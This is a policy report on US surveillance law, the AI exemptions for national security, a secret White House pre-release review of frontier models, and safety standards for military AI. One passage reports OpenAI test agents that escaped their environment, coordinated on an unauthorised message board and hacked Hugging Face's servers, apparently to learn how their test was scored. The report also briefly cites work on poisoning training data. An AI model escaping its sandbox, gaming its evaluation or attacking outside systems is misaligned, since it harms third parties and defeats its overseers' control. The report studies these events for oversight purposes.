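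"Minimisation" rules limit what agencies may keep and share about Americans, and Patel argues that language models erode these protections. If an agency replaces an American's name with a neutral label, a model could often identify the person from the remaining details. Separate rules govern "queries", which the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes as searches with a "term" or "identifier". The FBI needs approval and a written reason to search for a particular American, but an official could ask a model an open-ended question that names nobody and still get an American's messages.

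Much simpler software has already caused a similar problem. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts narrow search results to one American's messages without the approvals, reasons and records the law requires. The ruling is still secret, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites reports that the court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters and that the Justice Department appealed.

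Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the same court had approved another year of collection in March, so the surveillance can continue until 17 March 2027. The House had voted in April to renew the law until 2029 without a warrant requirement, but the Senate declined to take it up. The House then rejected a short extension after Democrats refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to Trump, was set to become temporary head of the intelligence agencies.

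By late November, congressional negotiators had not settled whether to include a renewal of Section 702 in the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes senior Democrats who want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, and opponents who want a warrant requirement first. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wants a prompt renewal because companies might otherwise stop complying.

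### What the exemptions leave out

AI laws could fill some of these gaps, but many exclude national security. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts systems that organisations market or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if they are private contractors. The Act tightly restricts live face recognition by police in public places. An intelligence service that uses the same software only for national security is exempt from those restrictions, though it must still follow human-rights law. If the police then borrow the system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use.

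The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, doesn't require governments to apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests, though those activities must still respect international human-rights law. The convention doesn't cover national defence. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* notes that most international agreements contain some exception of this kind. In the United States, the White House budget office requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it, but its rules exclude national-security systems.

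President Biden tried to fill the American gap with a memorandum on AI and national security in October 2024. The memorandum told agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. A framework published with it barred them from using AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and keep people in charge of it.

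An agency's chief AI officer could waive those safeguards in writing, for example if they would seriously impede critical operations. The bans could not be waived this way, but some were narrow. An agency that tracked a protester partly because of a suspected foreign connection could say it was not acting "solely" because of the protest.

The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the policy left national-security agencies to police themselves. Patel called the policy an important step forward but thought it gave agencies too much discretion and relied almost entirely on internal oversight. Guariglia worried that companies' trade secrets, added to government secrecy, could hide both the data and the mistakes from courts and independent auditors.

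President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its framework on 5 June 2026. The policy that replaced them requires AI use to respect civil liberties and privacy law, but leaves how agencies should ensure this to a new framework, due that September. Since the Constitution already forbids some of what Biden's framework banned, the greater loss may be the duty to test systems and assess their risks. Biden had created that duty by presidential policy, so Trump could end it without Congress.

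### Are the older safeguards enough?

The agencies say that existing rules already limit what they can do. The Pentagon's chief technology officer says that the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans, so AI contracts need no further limit. That argument depends on what counts as surveillance, and the Pentagon doesn't count its purchases of commercial data.

They have a better case on Section 702. Klein (2026), a former chairman of the government's privacy board, told the Senate that officials have carried out the reforms Congress passed in 2024 and that improper searches have fallen. The FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. It also reported that 98.9% of its searches followed the rules. At that rate, about 80 of the 2025 searches would have been violations.

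The secret ruling weakens these figures. The Brennan Center concluded in April that the 2025 counts were incomplete because they left out searches made with the filters. An agency can't include unlogged searches in its compliance rate, even if it checks the logged ones honestly. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* makes the same objection to the FBI director's claim of "over 99 percent" compliance.

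Still, a court noticed the problem and ordered a remedy, so the safeguards remain. In 2025, a federal judge in New York also ruled in *Hasbajrami* that the government needs a warrant to search the database for information about an American. The surveillance court has taken a different view.

AI could also protect privacy. A model could discard irrelevant messages before anyone read them, or check that every search had a proper written reason. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a student article in the Texas Law Review, argues that the law should be based on whether a person can observe the data. Under that test, a machine that scans a million messages and shows nobody the results does little harm. But an agency normally scans messages to find some worth reading, and a model that makes this easier may lead officials to read more of them. To support the claim that AI reduces how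 many private messages people read, the agencies would need to publish how many messages people read, and how many errors they made, with and without AI.

In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) argues that the existing rules are too strict in the wrong places because they treat data as records that an agency stores and retrieves, which makes little sense for a model that learns from text. Feldman says this effectively prevents agencies from building their own models and pushes them towards commercial ones that are harder to inspect. Feldman proposes exempting models with verifiable privacy protections and distinguishing between storing information and learning from it. However, language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so the protections would have to prevent that.

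All of these safeguards depend on independent oversight, which has weakened. In January 2025 Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had been the main independent watchdog for Section 702. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* says the board can no longer issue new oversight reports. In 2023 the board had found that agencies had not shown that warrantless searches for information about Americans were nearly as valuable as the Section 702 programme as a whole.

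That same month Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The Justice Department's inspector general continued to work and reported in October 2025 that the FBI's internal auditing office was understaffed and that the bureau was merging it into another division. The inspector general could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past". Officials also missed a legal deadline of 13 September 2026 to release the March ruling or a summary of it, so the public can't read the most relevant evidence while Congress decides whether to renew the law.

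### How much is due to the framing?

Much of this surveillance would have grown even if no one had called AI a security matter. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008, and the purchases from the prayer app became public in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The Cato Institute (2026) says efforts to get around privacy limits are also older than AI. Private companies built the language models mainly for other customers, and any agency with more material than its staff could read would have wanted them.

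The exemptions are older too. The EU's treaties reserve national security to its member states, and American law has treated national-security computer systems separately since the 1980s. Most of the powers described here grew out of fears of terrorism and foreign spies, so it would be unfair to blame them on people who warned about AI catastrophes.

The framing probably matters more in determining what the exemptions cover. A civilian regulator that tests a model for bias or errors can usually publish its results. If an intelligence agency takes over the testing, the work may become secret and the civilian rules may no longer apply. The framing can also direct attention away from privacy. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that people concerned about the spread of dangerous AI worry about data that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but neglect the personal information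 in the same models, which armed forces can use for surveillance and targeting.

Some officials and companies describe commercial data as a strategic resource in the contest with China, which adds a reason to leave such gaps open. An opinion article for Fox News that praises the scale of American investment in AI also warns that, to defeat China, the country could "quietly build the same architecture of control".

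Congress could limit the harm without settling whether AI is a security matter. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act* (H.R. 7901) would require a warrant for location information and web-browsing records, and would limit how intelligence agencies acquire Americans' data. Officials could still check whether an American appears in the Section 702 database. Except in emergencies, though, they would need evidence and a warrant to read that person's messages, even if an AI model had flagged the person.

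## Who reviews frontier models in secret, and who can check them?

When the US government examines a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) before its release, nobody outside the executive branch has a role like the one a judge would have if an agency needed a warrant to read messages. Officials set up a formal system for these reviews in the summer of 2026 and have refused to publish its rules.

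### What the order sets up

President Trump created the system on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave a group of departments 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking and other cyber tasks. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered and must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director in the White House, but the order gives none of them a veto.

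The same departments had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" get it. The government helps choose these partners, who are meant to use their early access to protect critical infrastructure. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' early access lasts, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

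The order also says this part doesn't authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But a later clause says the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer couldn't use the order to sue if a review took 60 days.

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that often ignored its developer's instructions, might fall below the threshold if it was mediocre at hacking.

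The framework is secret, but Axios has reported some of its contents. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes authoritarian government, summarises the reports in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). According to these reports, the framework applies to closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define "closed" or "advanced". During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees can make only limited use of it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

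The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. In British tests, one Chinese open model was only months behind American ones at hacking, so an ability that officials hold back in a closed model could be available in an open one within a year.

### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary "in name only". He writes that the administration sets the standard a model must meet and decides who can use it early and when the public can have it. In his view, these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone.

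According to this account, developers comply because of what happened to Anthropic. Ten days after Trump signed the order, BIS gave the company ninety minutes to comply with the directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI soon held back the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

OpenAI was openly reluctant, saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Some on the right agree with Conner. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says the order creates a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

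The penalty is the least certain part of Conner's argument. In an ordinary licensing system, going ahead without permission is illegal. Anthropic had not skipped the new review, because the framework did not exist yet, and the company says the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. No developer is known to have refused a review and released a covered model anyway, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did. Still, a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product in an afternoon has good reason to accept a review.

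Just Security argues that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing, because the order cites no statute that permits it. But a court can intervene only if someone sues, and a developer that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. This makes informal pressure harder to contest than a licensing law would be.

Conner grants that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries about what officials could do with the same power in secret. For example, they could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. He has no evidence that anyone has done this, but he argues that outsiders would not know if they had.

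### Sixty withheld pages

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was finished but would not say what was in it. The White House went through it with selected companies the next day. On 7 August Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

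On its page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group agrees that frontier models need rigorous safety and security tests. That month, more than two dozen organisations on the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

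The government answered by letter on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small AI news site, goes through the index that came with the letter.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; internal deliberation and legal privilege |
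| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal privilege |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming cleared partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the same statute; confidential business information |

The national-security exemption, Exemption 1, applies only to information that officials have properly classified. That limit seems to conflict with what a White House official told Axios in August, that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) treats this remark as an admission that the framework isn't classified. It adds that the order describes only the benchmark as classified, and that the group isn't asking for the benchmark or the thresholds.

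The official's remark was looser than that, since it was about "things" in general. The framework may also quote a classified threshold, which would make only part of it classified. But the government must release whatever it can reasonably separate, and it says it can separate nothing. Officials may also have classified the document after August. The rules allow this even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official directs it and the government hasn't already made the information public. Bot Mutiny's account of the index doesn't show which of these happened.

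If the framework turned out to be unclassified, the government could still win on other grounds, though these have weaknesses too. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but that law mainly protects technical information about threats that companies give the government, and officials wrote the framework themselves. The exemption for internal deliberation generally doesn't let an agency hide the rules it applies, and the White House had shown these rules to companies. The government also claims a privilege for the president's communications, which may be harder to overcome.

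The 28 messages are the best public evidence for Conner's view. The government says it drew the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Officials then wrote to tell the developers which partners they had cleared. The first message is dated five weeks before the framework was finished. Sam Altman's complaint about the government "picking the customers" seems to have been fairly accurate.

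The government cites the draft executive order as its record on legal authority, which suggests its search found no finished legal opinion. In the documents it had reviewed by 6 November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. A judge can read the pages in private before deciding, though judges usually defer to the government on what is classified.

### The case for keeping tests secret

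The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. One good reason is that a realistic test of hacking ability may contain working attacks, which would help criminals if published. Another is that public tests stop measuring much once developers train their models on the answers.

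Secret thresholds are easier to dispute, but the government can argue that a developer who knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it during the review and improve it afterwards. Attackers who knew the names of trusted partners might learn which power companies were repairing flaws that a new model had found.

None of this explains why the public can't know who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a developer can appeal. Keeping those details secret doesn't make the tests harder to cheat on, and it prevents outsiders from noticing if officials treat two similar models differently.

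### What a pre-release review would have missed

In July 2026, while the departments were still writing the framework, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Press accounts called it the first cyberattack that AI systems had both conceived and carried out. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

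OpenAI invited two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They reconstructed events from about 1,300 agent transcripts. About 1,200 agents had been coordinating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. OpenAI published its own 37-page technical report on the same day, 26 August, and described the safeguards it planned to add.

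Protect Democracy contrasts this openness with the government's secrecy. Outside researchers trying to prevent another breach can't tell whether the government tests for this kind of failure, or whether its requirements conflict with the safeguards they recommend. The comparison is slightly unfair, since describing a past attack reveals less than publishing a test still in use. But OpenAI let outsiders examine its evidence, and the government has not let them examine its framework.

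The breach also shows that a review just before release can come too late. These agents did their damage during internal testing. A benchmark for hacking ability might have shown that the model was dangerous, but the order doesn't require a developer to submit a model at that stage, or at all. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, which works on AI law and policy, wants the law to require companies to report serious incidents, with investigators who can follow up. He also wants the government to know more about how developers use models internally. These measures would address the Hugging Face problem more directly than 30 days of access before release.

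### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page agreement with Trump at the White House. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an audit by an outside firm and a review by each company's board. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they also agreed to work to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that fits what happened to Hugging Face.

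Trump called the accord "morally binding". It appears to have no legal force, and he has ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Outside audits would still be useful if the auditors could examine models in internal use and publish their findings. But nothing in these accounts of the accord commits the companies to publishing the audits.

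Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August, leads it. The vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice-President JD Vance and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

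The White House has released few details, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter reported by other news outlets. The force is to study biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services. It will also consider whether AI developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. It has 120 days to send Trump a report, which must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do. If the clock started with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

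Putting Clayton in charge gives the intelligence agencies a larger part in AI policy. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that they had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models. But Clayton is also a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and two of his three vice chairs run civilian agencies. The force therefore extends beyond the intelligence agencies, though it has no members from Congress or the courts. Michael, one of the vice chairs, is in an awkward position because his department has been fighting Anthropic in court.

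Kupor has gone further than the accord. In an October interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said the government wouldn't just "sit around and wait for the companies" to report that they had done their work. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check the results and enforce the rules. These were options, and the task force has no known power to impose them. Representative Lori Trahan criticised the task force for lacking a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

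### How could outsiders check the reviewers?

Clayton has pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve, which worked with the financial industry to develop ways of measuring risk. The Fed's annual stress tests offer a useful precedent for AI. The Fed publishes an imaginary recession, estimates how much each large bank would lose in it and announces the results. Banks' minimum capital requirements are also public. But for years the Fed withheld full details of the models it used to estimate losses, partly to prevent banks from tailoring their investments to the models. Banking groups sued over this secrecy in 2024, and the Fed later proposed publishing the models.

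An AI review could similarly combine published thresholds with classified tests. For example, officials might announce that a model is covered if it can break into a simulated company network in half of its attempts, but keep the network's design secret. Developers could then predict roughly how a model would be treated, and outsiders could argue that the threshold was too high or too low. Officials could also publish some results, as British and American testers did for Kimi K3. They reported how far the model got in a simulated attack without explaining how to carry it out.

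The public would still have to trust that officials had scored each model honestly. Anton Leicht's proposal to divide the state's power over AI among intelligence and civilian agencies, Congress and outside parties would help. The NSA could run the classified tests while a civilian agency decided whether to restrict a model, which matters because the NSA also collects software vulnerabilities for its own operations. Members of Congress with access to secrets could examine the tests, and outside auditors could examine the developers. Involving more people would cause delays and make leaks more likely, but it would also make it harder for a single official to hide a bad result or favour a company.

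Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose each use of it, courts could review it and Congress might be able to override it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court similarly ruled that film censors could hold back a film only briefly before they had to approve it or go to court and prove their case. Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects AI models, but the same procedure could work for them. Officials could still stop a dangerous model within ninety minutes, as BIS did in June, and would then have a few days to convince a judge.

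Conner describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both now before Congress, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. Trump could veto either one, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. Congress can hold hearings without his consent, which Conner also recommends. When Democrats take control of the House in January, its committees will be able to subpoena the seven-page framework, though the White House could fight the subpoenas in court too.

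## Has the race argument lowered safety standards for military AI?

The benchmark in the government's secret review measures how good a model is at hacking, not whether it translates intercepted phone calls reliably enough to help choose a target. Engineers who build reactors, aircraft and weapons have long-established methods for deciding whether a system is safe enough for a particular job. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI developers and AI safety organisations are replacing those methods with looser ones and justifying this by pointing to a race with China and the risk of human extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West both work at the AI Now Institute.

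Khlaaf and West call the lowering of safety standards "safety revisionism". In their account, no public body has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable, so developers have set their own standards, using the vocabulary of safety engineering without its content. Officials who believe they are in a race accept those standards, and armed forces adopt systems that would fail the older tests. Khlaaf and West expect this to kill soldiers and civilians and to leave the United States weaker against China. They also fear that civilian standards will follow, because military and civilian engineers borrow from each other.

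### Starr's numbers, and who should choose them

They use "risk tolerance" for the amount of risk a society will bear, and "risk threshold" for the level above which someone must act to reduce the risk. They follow Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal study of technological risk. Experts can estimate how many people a reactor is likely to kill, but whether that number is acceptable depends on what people value. Starr thought technologists in a democracy should only provide the estimate, and he saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts also decided whether the risk was acceptable.

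Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered equal to the risks people normally accept in daily life. In a town of 100,000 people beside a plant, that limit would permit ten deaths a year. Engineers would aim for a much lower figure to allow for errors in their estimates.

Khlaaf and West give two inconsistent figures for the lower target, 10^-8 deaths a year per person and 0.1 per million people. The first equals 0.01 per million, a tenth of the second. They copied the mismatch from Starr's abstract. In a review for RAND, *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Solomon and Nelson (1982) took the target as 10^-8, or one death in the town every thousand years. They doubted that a target 10,000 times stricter than the limit was much use, because so wide a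 gap might cancel the benefit of having a number at all.

The history of nuclear safety only partly supports Khlaaf and West. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), nobody had a method for calculating the overall safety of the common type of reactor until 1975, when dozens were already running. The commission began to set numerical goals only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Solomon and Nelson then found about 90 competing proposals and little consensus. The highest proposed limit on how often a reactor core might melt was 9,000 times the lowest.

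The commission held two workshops with industry, public-interest groups and academics, asked for public comments in 1982, tried out a revised policy and adopted a final one in 1986. Under the trial version, accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. At American accident rates, this is roughly 0.5 deaths a year per million people, about 200 times stricter than Starr's upper limit. In *Risk Management and Decision Rules for Light Water Reactors*, Griesmeyer and Okrent (1981) divided the work much as Starr had, calling the choice of goals "predominantly social and political".

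Khlaaf and West are right that a public process could produce a usable threshold even during the Cold War. But industry had a large part in that process. Starr worked for the electricity industry's research institute and, the NRC says, wanted to rely heavily on companies' financial interest in protecting their plants. He had earlier argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that society had found acceptable levels of risk by trial, error and correction. That is closer to how AI companies release products than to the deliberation Khlaaf and West want.

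The nuclear example also concerns civilian power stations. The Pentagon's own safety standard, MIL-STD-882, ranks hazards by severity and likelihood, and department officials decide which remaining risks to accept. They answer to elected leaders, but voters rarely hear about these decisions. The armed forces have never had a publicly debated threshold, so setting one for military AI would mostly add a new safeguard.

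### What "safety case" and "red-teaming" mean

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting, and a regulator can reject it. Engineers start with a threshold for acceptable risk. They then list the hazards, work out how each failure could cause harm and show that their precautions keep the risk below the threshold.

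One common scale defines such thresholds as numerical failure rates, grouped into four "safety integrity levels". For example, if a weapon has a function that should abort a strike when civilians enter the area, the loosest level allows that function to fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed. The strictest level allows between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework describes a safety case as a basis for setting a "robustness target", when a safety case is supposed to prove that a system meets a target someone else has set. They also criticise developers' promises to show that a model won't autonomously undermine safety measures or cause a "large-scale catastrophe". Without a number or a definition of "catastrophe", outsiders can't check whether developers have kept these promises.

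The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether its defenders notice and respond. In AI, it usually means prompting a model to produce harmful answers and using the results to improve its safeguards. Khlaaf and West think the nearest engineering equivalent is stress-testing, in which engineers try extreme inputs to find unknown failures. A stress test still has to specify what the system will be used for, because a model that refuses to explain how to make nerve gas may still mistranslate Arabic.

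This criticism holds for any system the armed forces use. General benchmarks are weak evidence of reliability in a particular job, and Khlaaf and West compare relying on them to certifying a "generic" vehicle without knowing whether it will fly. But the company frameworks they quote were mainly written to decide whether a developer can safely train or release a general model. A military buyer would be wrong to accept such a framework as proof that a targeting system works, but Khlaaf and West give little direct evidence that any buyer has done this.

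They also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on average error rates alone, but a commander choosing between exhausted translators and a machine still needs to know which makes more mistakes and which makes deadlier ones.

### From personal data to target lists

In their 2024 paper *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objected to policymakers' focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They wanted more attention to the existing military use of AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

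The authors use "foundation models" to mean general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Almost no model in 2024 had used enough computing power to fall under Biden's reporting rule, so the rule did not cover the models the military was then trying out. The authors want developers to remove personal data from training sets, because an army or an adversary could use it to find people. They also suggest that armed forces may have to keep their systems completely separate from commercial models.

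One reason for separation is that outsiders can tamper with a commercial model's training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could have spent about $60 on expired web addresses and gained the ability to alter 0.01% of some large image collections. An army that adapts a public model inherits these weaknesses, and its enemies can study the public version.

*Mind the Gap* goes too far in calling debate about publishing model weights "futile" on the grounds that attackers can extract information through ordinary queries. In another study, Carlini's team recovered one layer of some older OpenAI models this way, but that is far from a working copy. Keeping the weights secret still makes theft harder, even if it doesn't stop attackers from extracting personal data through queries.

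The main examples in both papers come from Gaza. The Israeli army used a system called Gospel to suggest buildings to attack, Lavender to rate people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy to alert officers when a suspect went home. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that about 10% of its choices were errors. They said they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each name. The army disputed the account and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

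None of the three is a foundation model, as *Mind the Gap* acknowledges. But the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the army also used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. In March 2024 its use of the two companies' AI was nearly 200 times higher than just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The army used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, and checked the results against its own targeting systems. One officer described catching an error in which the only evidence against a group of people was a spreadsheet titled "finals" that listed students taking exams.

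Khlaaf and West warn that such errors build up as one system's output becomes another's input. Suppose AI systems transcribe a message, translate it, identify the speaker and estimate the number of civilians nearby, and each step is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all four steps will be right only about 81% of the time. The civilian estimate may be right less than 95% of the time. One Israeli method estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile-phone data, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none.

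American forces have since used language models in combat operations. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude, through Palantir's software, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The newspaper later reported that the US command for the Middle East used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. These reports confirm that the military has used language models in the ways *Mind the Gap* warned about, but they don't show how often the model was wrong or whether a mistake killed anyone.

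### What AI safety researchers can answer

Many AI safety researchers want much of what Khlaaf and West want. In "Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose that developers state how much risk would be too much, and conclude that regulators should ultimately set that limit. The same year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues published a guide to safety cases for advanced AI. The guide is meant to make developers justify a system before they deploy it, though Khlaaf and West cite it as an example of loose definitions.

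The two camps disagree more about what to do while nobody can measure the risk well. Koessler and her co-authors think estimates of catastrophic risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on, so they advise companies to rely mainly on what a model can do. Khlaaf and West regard capability tests as a poor substitute for safety engineering. The nuclear regulators also had trouble measuring risk, though less than AI companies do. Solomon and Nelson found that none of the 90 proposals dealt adequately with uncertain data, yet the commission set a goal and told its staff to use the numbers as an aid to judgement.

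Khlaaf and West have the better answer for a translation tool in an intelligence unit, since testers can compare its output with skilled translators' work and count the errors. No comparable record of failures exists for a future model that might deceive its developers, so capability tests may be the best evidence available in that case.

Safety advocates have also campaigned against some military uses of AI, so it is unfair to treat them as a lobby for military AI. In 2018 Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute organised a pledge not to help build lethal autonomous weapons, and thousands of researchers, including DeepMind's founders, signed it.

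One of those founders also provides some of the best evidence for Khlaaf and West. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and had signed the pledge. In a post explaining the new principles, he and a colleague cited global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead. So a company that takes extinction risk seriously appealed to a race while relaxing a limit on military work. But the limit covered what Google would build, not how thoroughly anyone would test it.

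### Did their arguments change what the Pentagon does?

The Pentagon wanted AI before it heard much from the AI safety community. It started Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Its leaders were already worried about Chinese and Russian weapons, and contractors had products to sell. After ChatGPT appeared, any large organisation with many documents had an obvious reason to try language models.

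Khlaaf and West's main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up in 2023 to study how it could use generative AI. They say it evaluated general capabilities when it should have applied established safety methods, and that it ended in a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also concede that few details of the unit's testing methods are public. That phrase makes looser testing plausible, but a unit can experiment quickly and still test carefully before it puts a system into service. Within the department, the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, urged caution, writing in 2023 that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

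Israel's use of military AI is harder to explain by the race argument. The Israeli army was fighting a war in neighbouring Gaza, which was reason enough to want targets faster, regardless of any theory about China or superintelligence. The war is strong evidence that armies under pressure will rely on error-prone AI, but weak evidence that AI safety organisations caused them to.

Khlaaf and West also quote Vice-President Vance's remark that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". They think he could dismiss safety so easily because AI researchers had stopped using the word to mean things like reliable power plants. He may simply have disliked regulation, but either way he was rejecting the AI safety community's advice.

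The clearest signs of lower standards came after Khlaaf and West published their paper. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the office that independently oversees weapons testing by about half, citing mainly efficiency. His AI strategy of January 2026 described military AI as a race and ordered the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully follow its users' intentions. Khlaaf and West had warned about almost exactly this trade-off.

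The race argument has probably weakened caution in the Pentagon, at least since 2026. But the officials who used it belong to an administration that was openly hostile to much of the AI safety movement, and military rivalry gives them a reason to hurry even if nobody mentions extinction. Companies that promote both the race and their own models bear more responsibility than researchers who ask for thresholds. To show that AI developers' definitions lowered the standard, investigators would need the Pentagon's test requirements for similar targeting tools from before and after it adopted commercial models, and those documents are mostly secret.

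## What happened when Anthropic set limits on military use?

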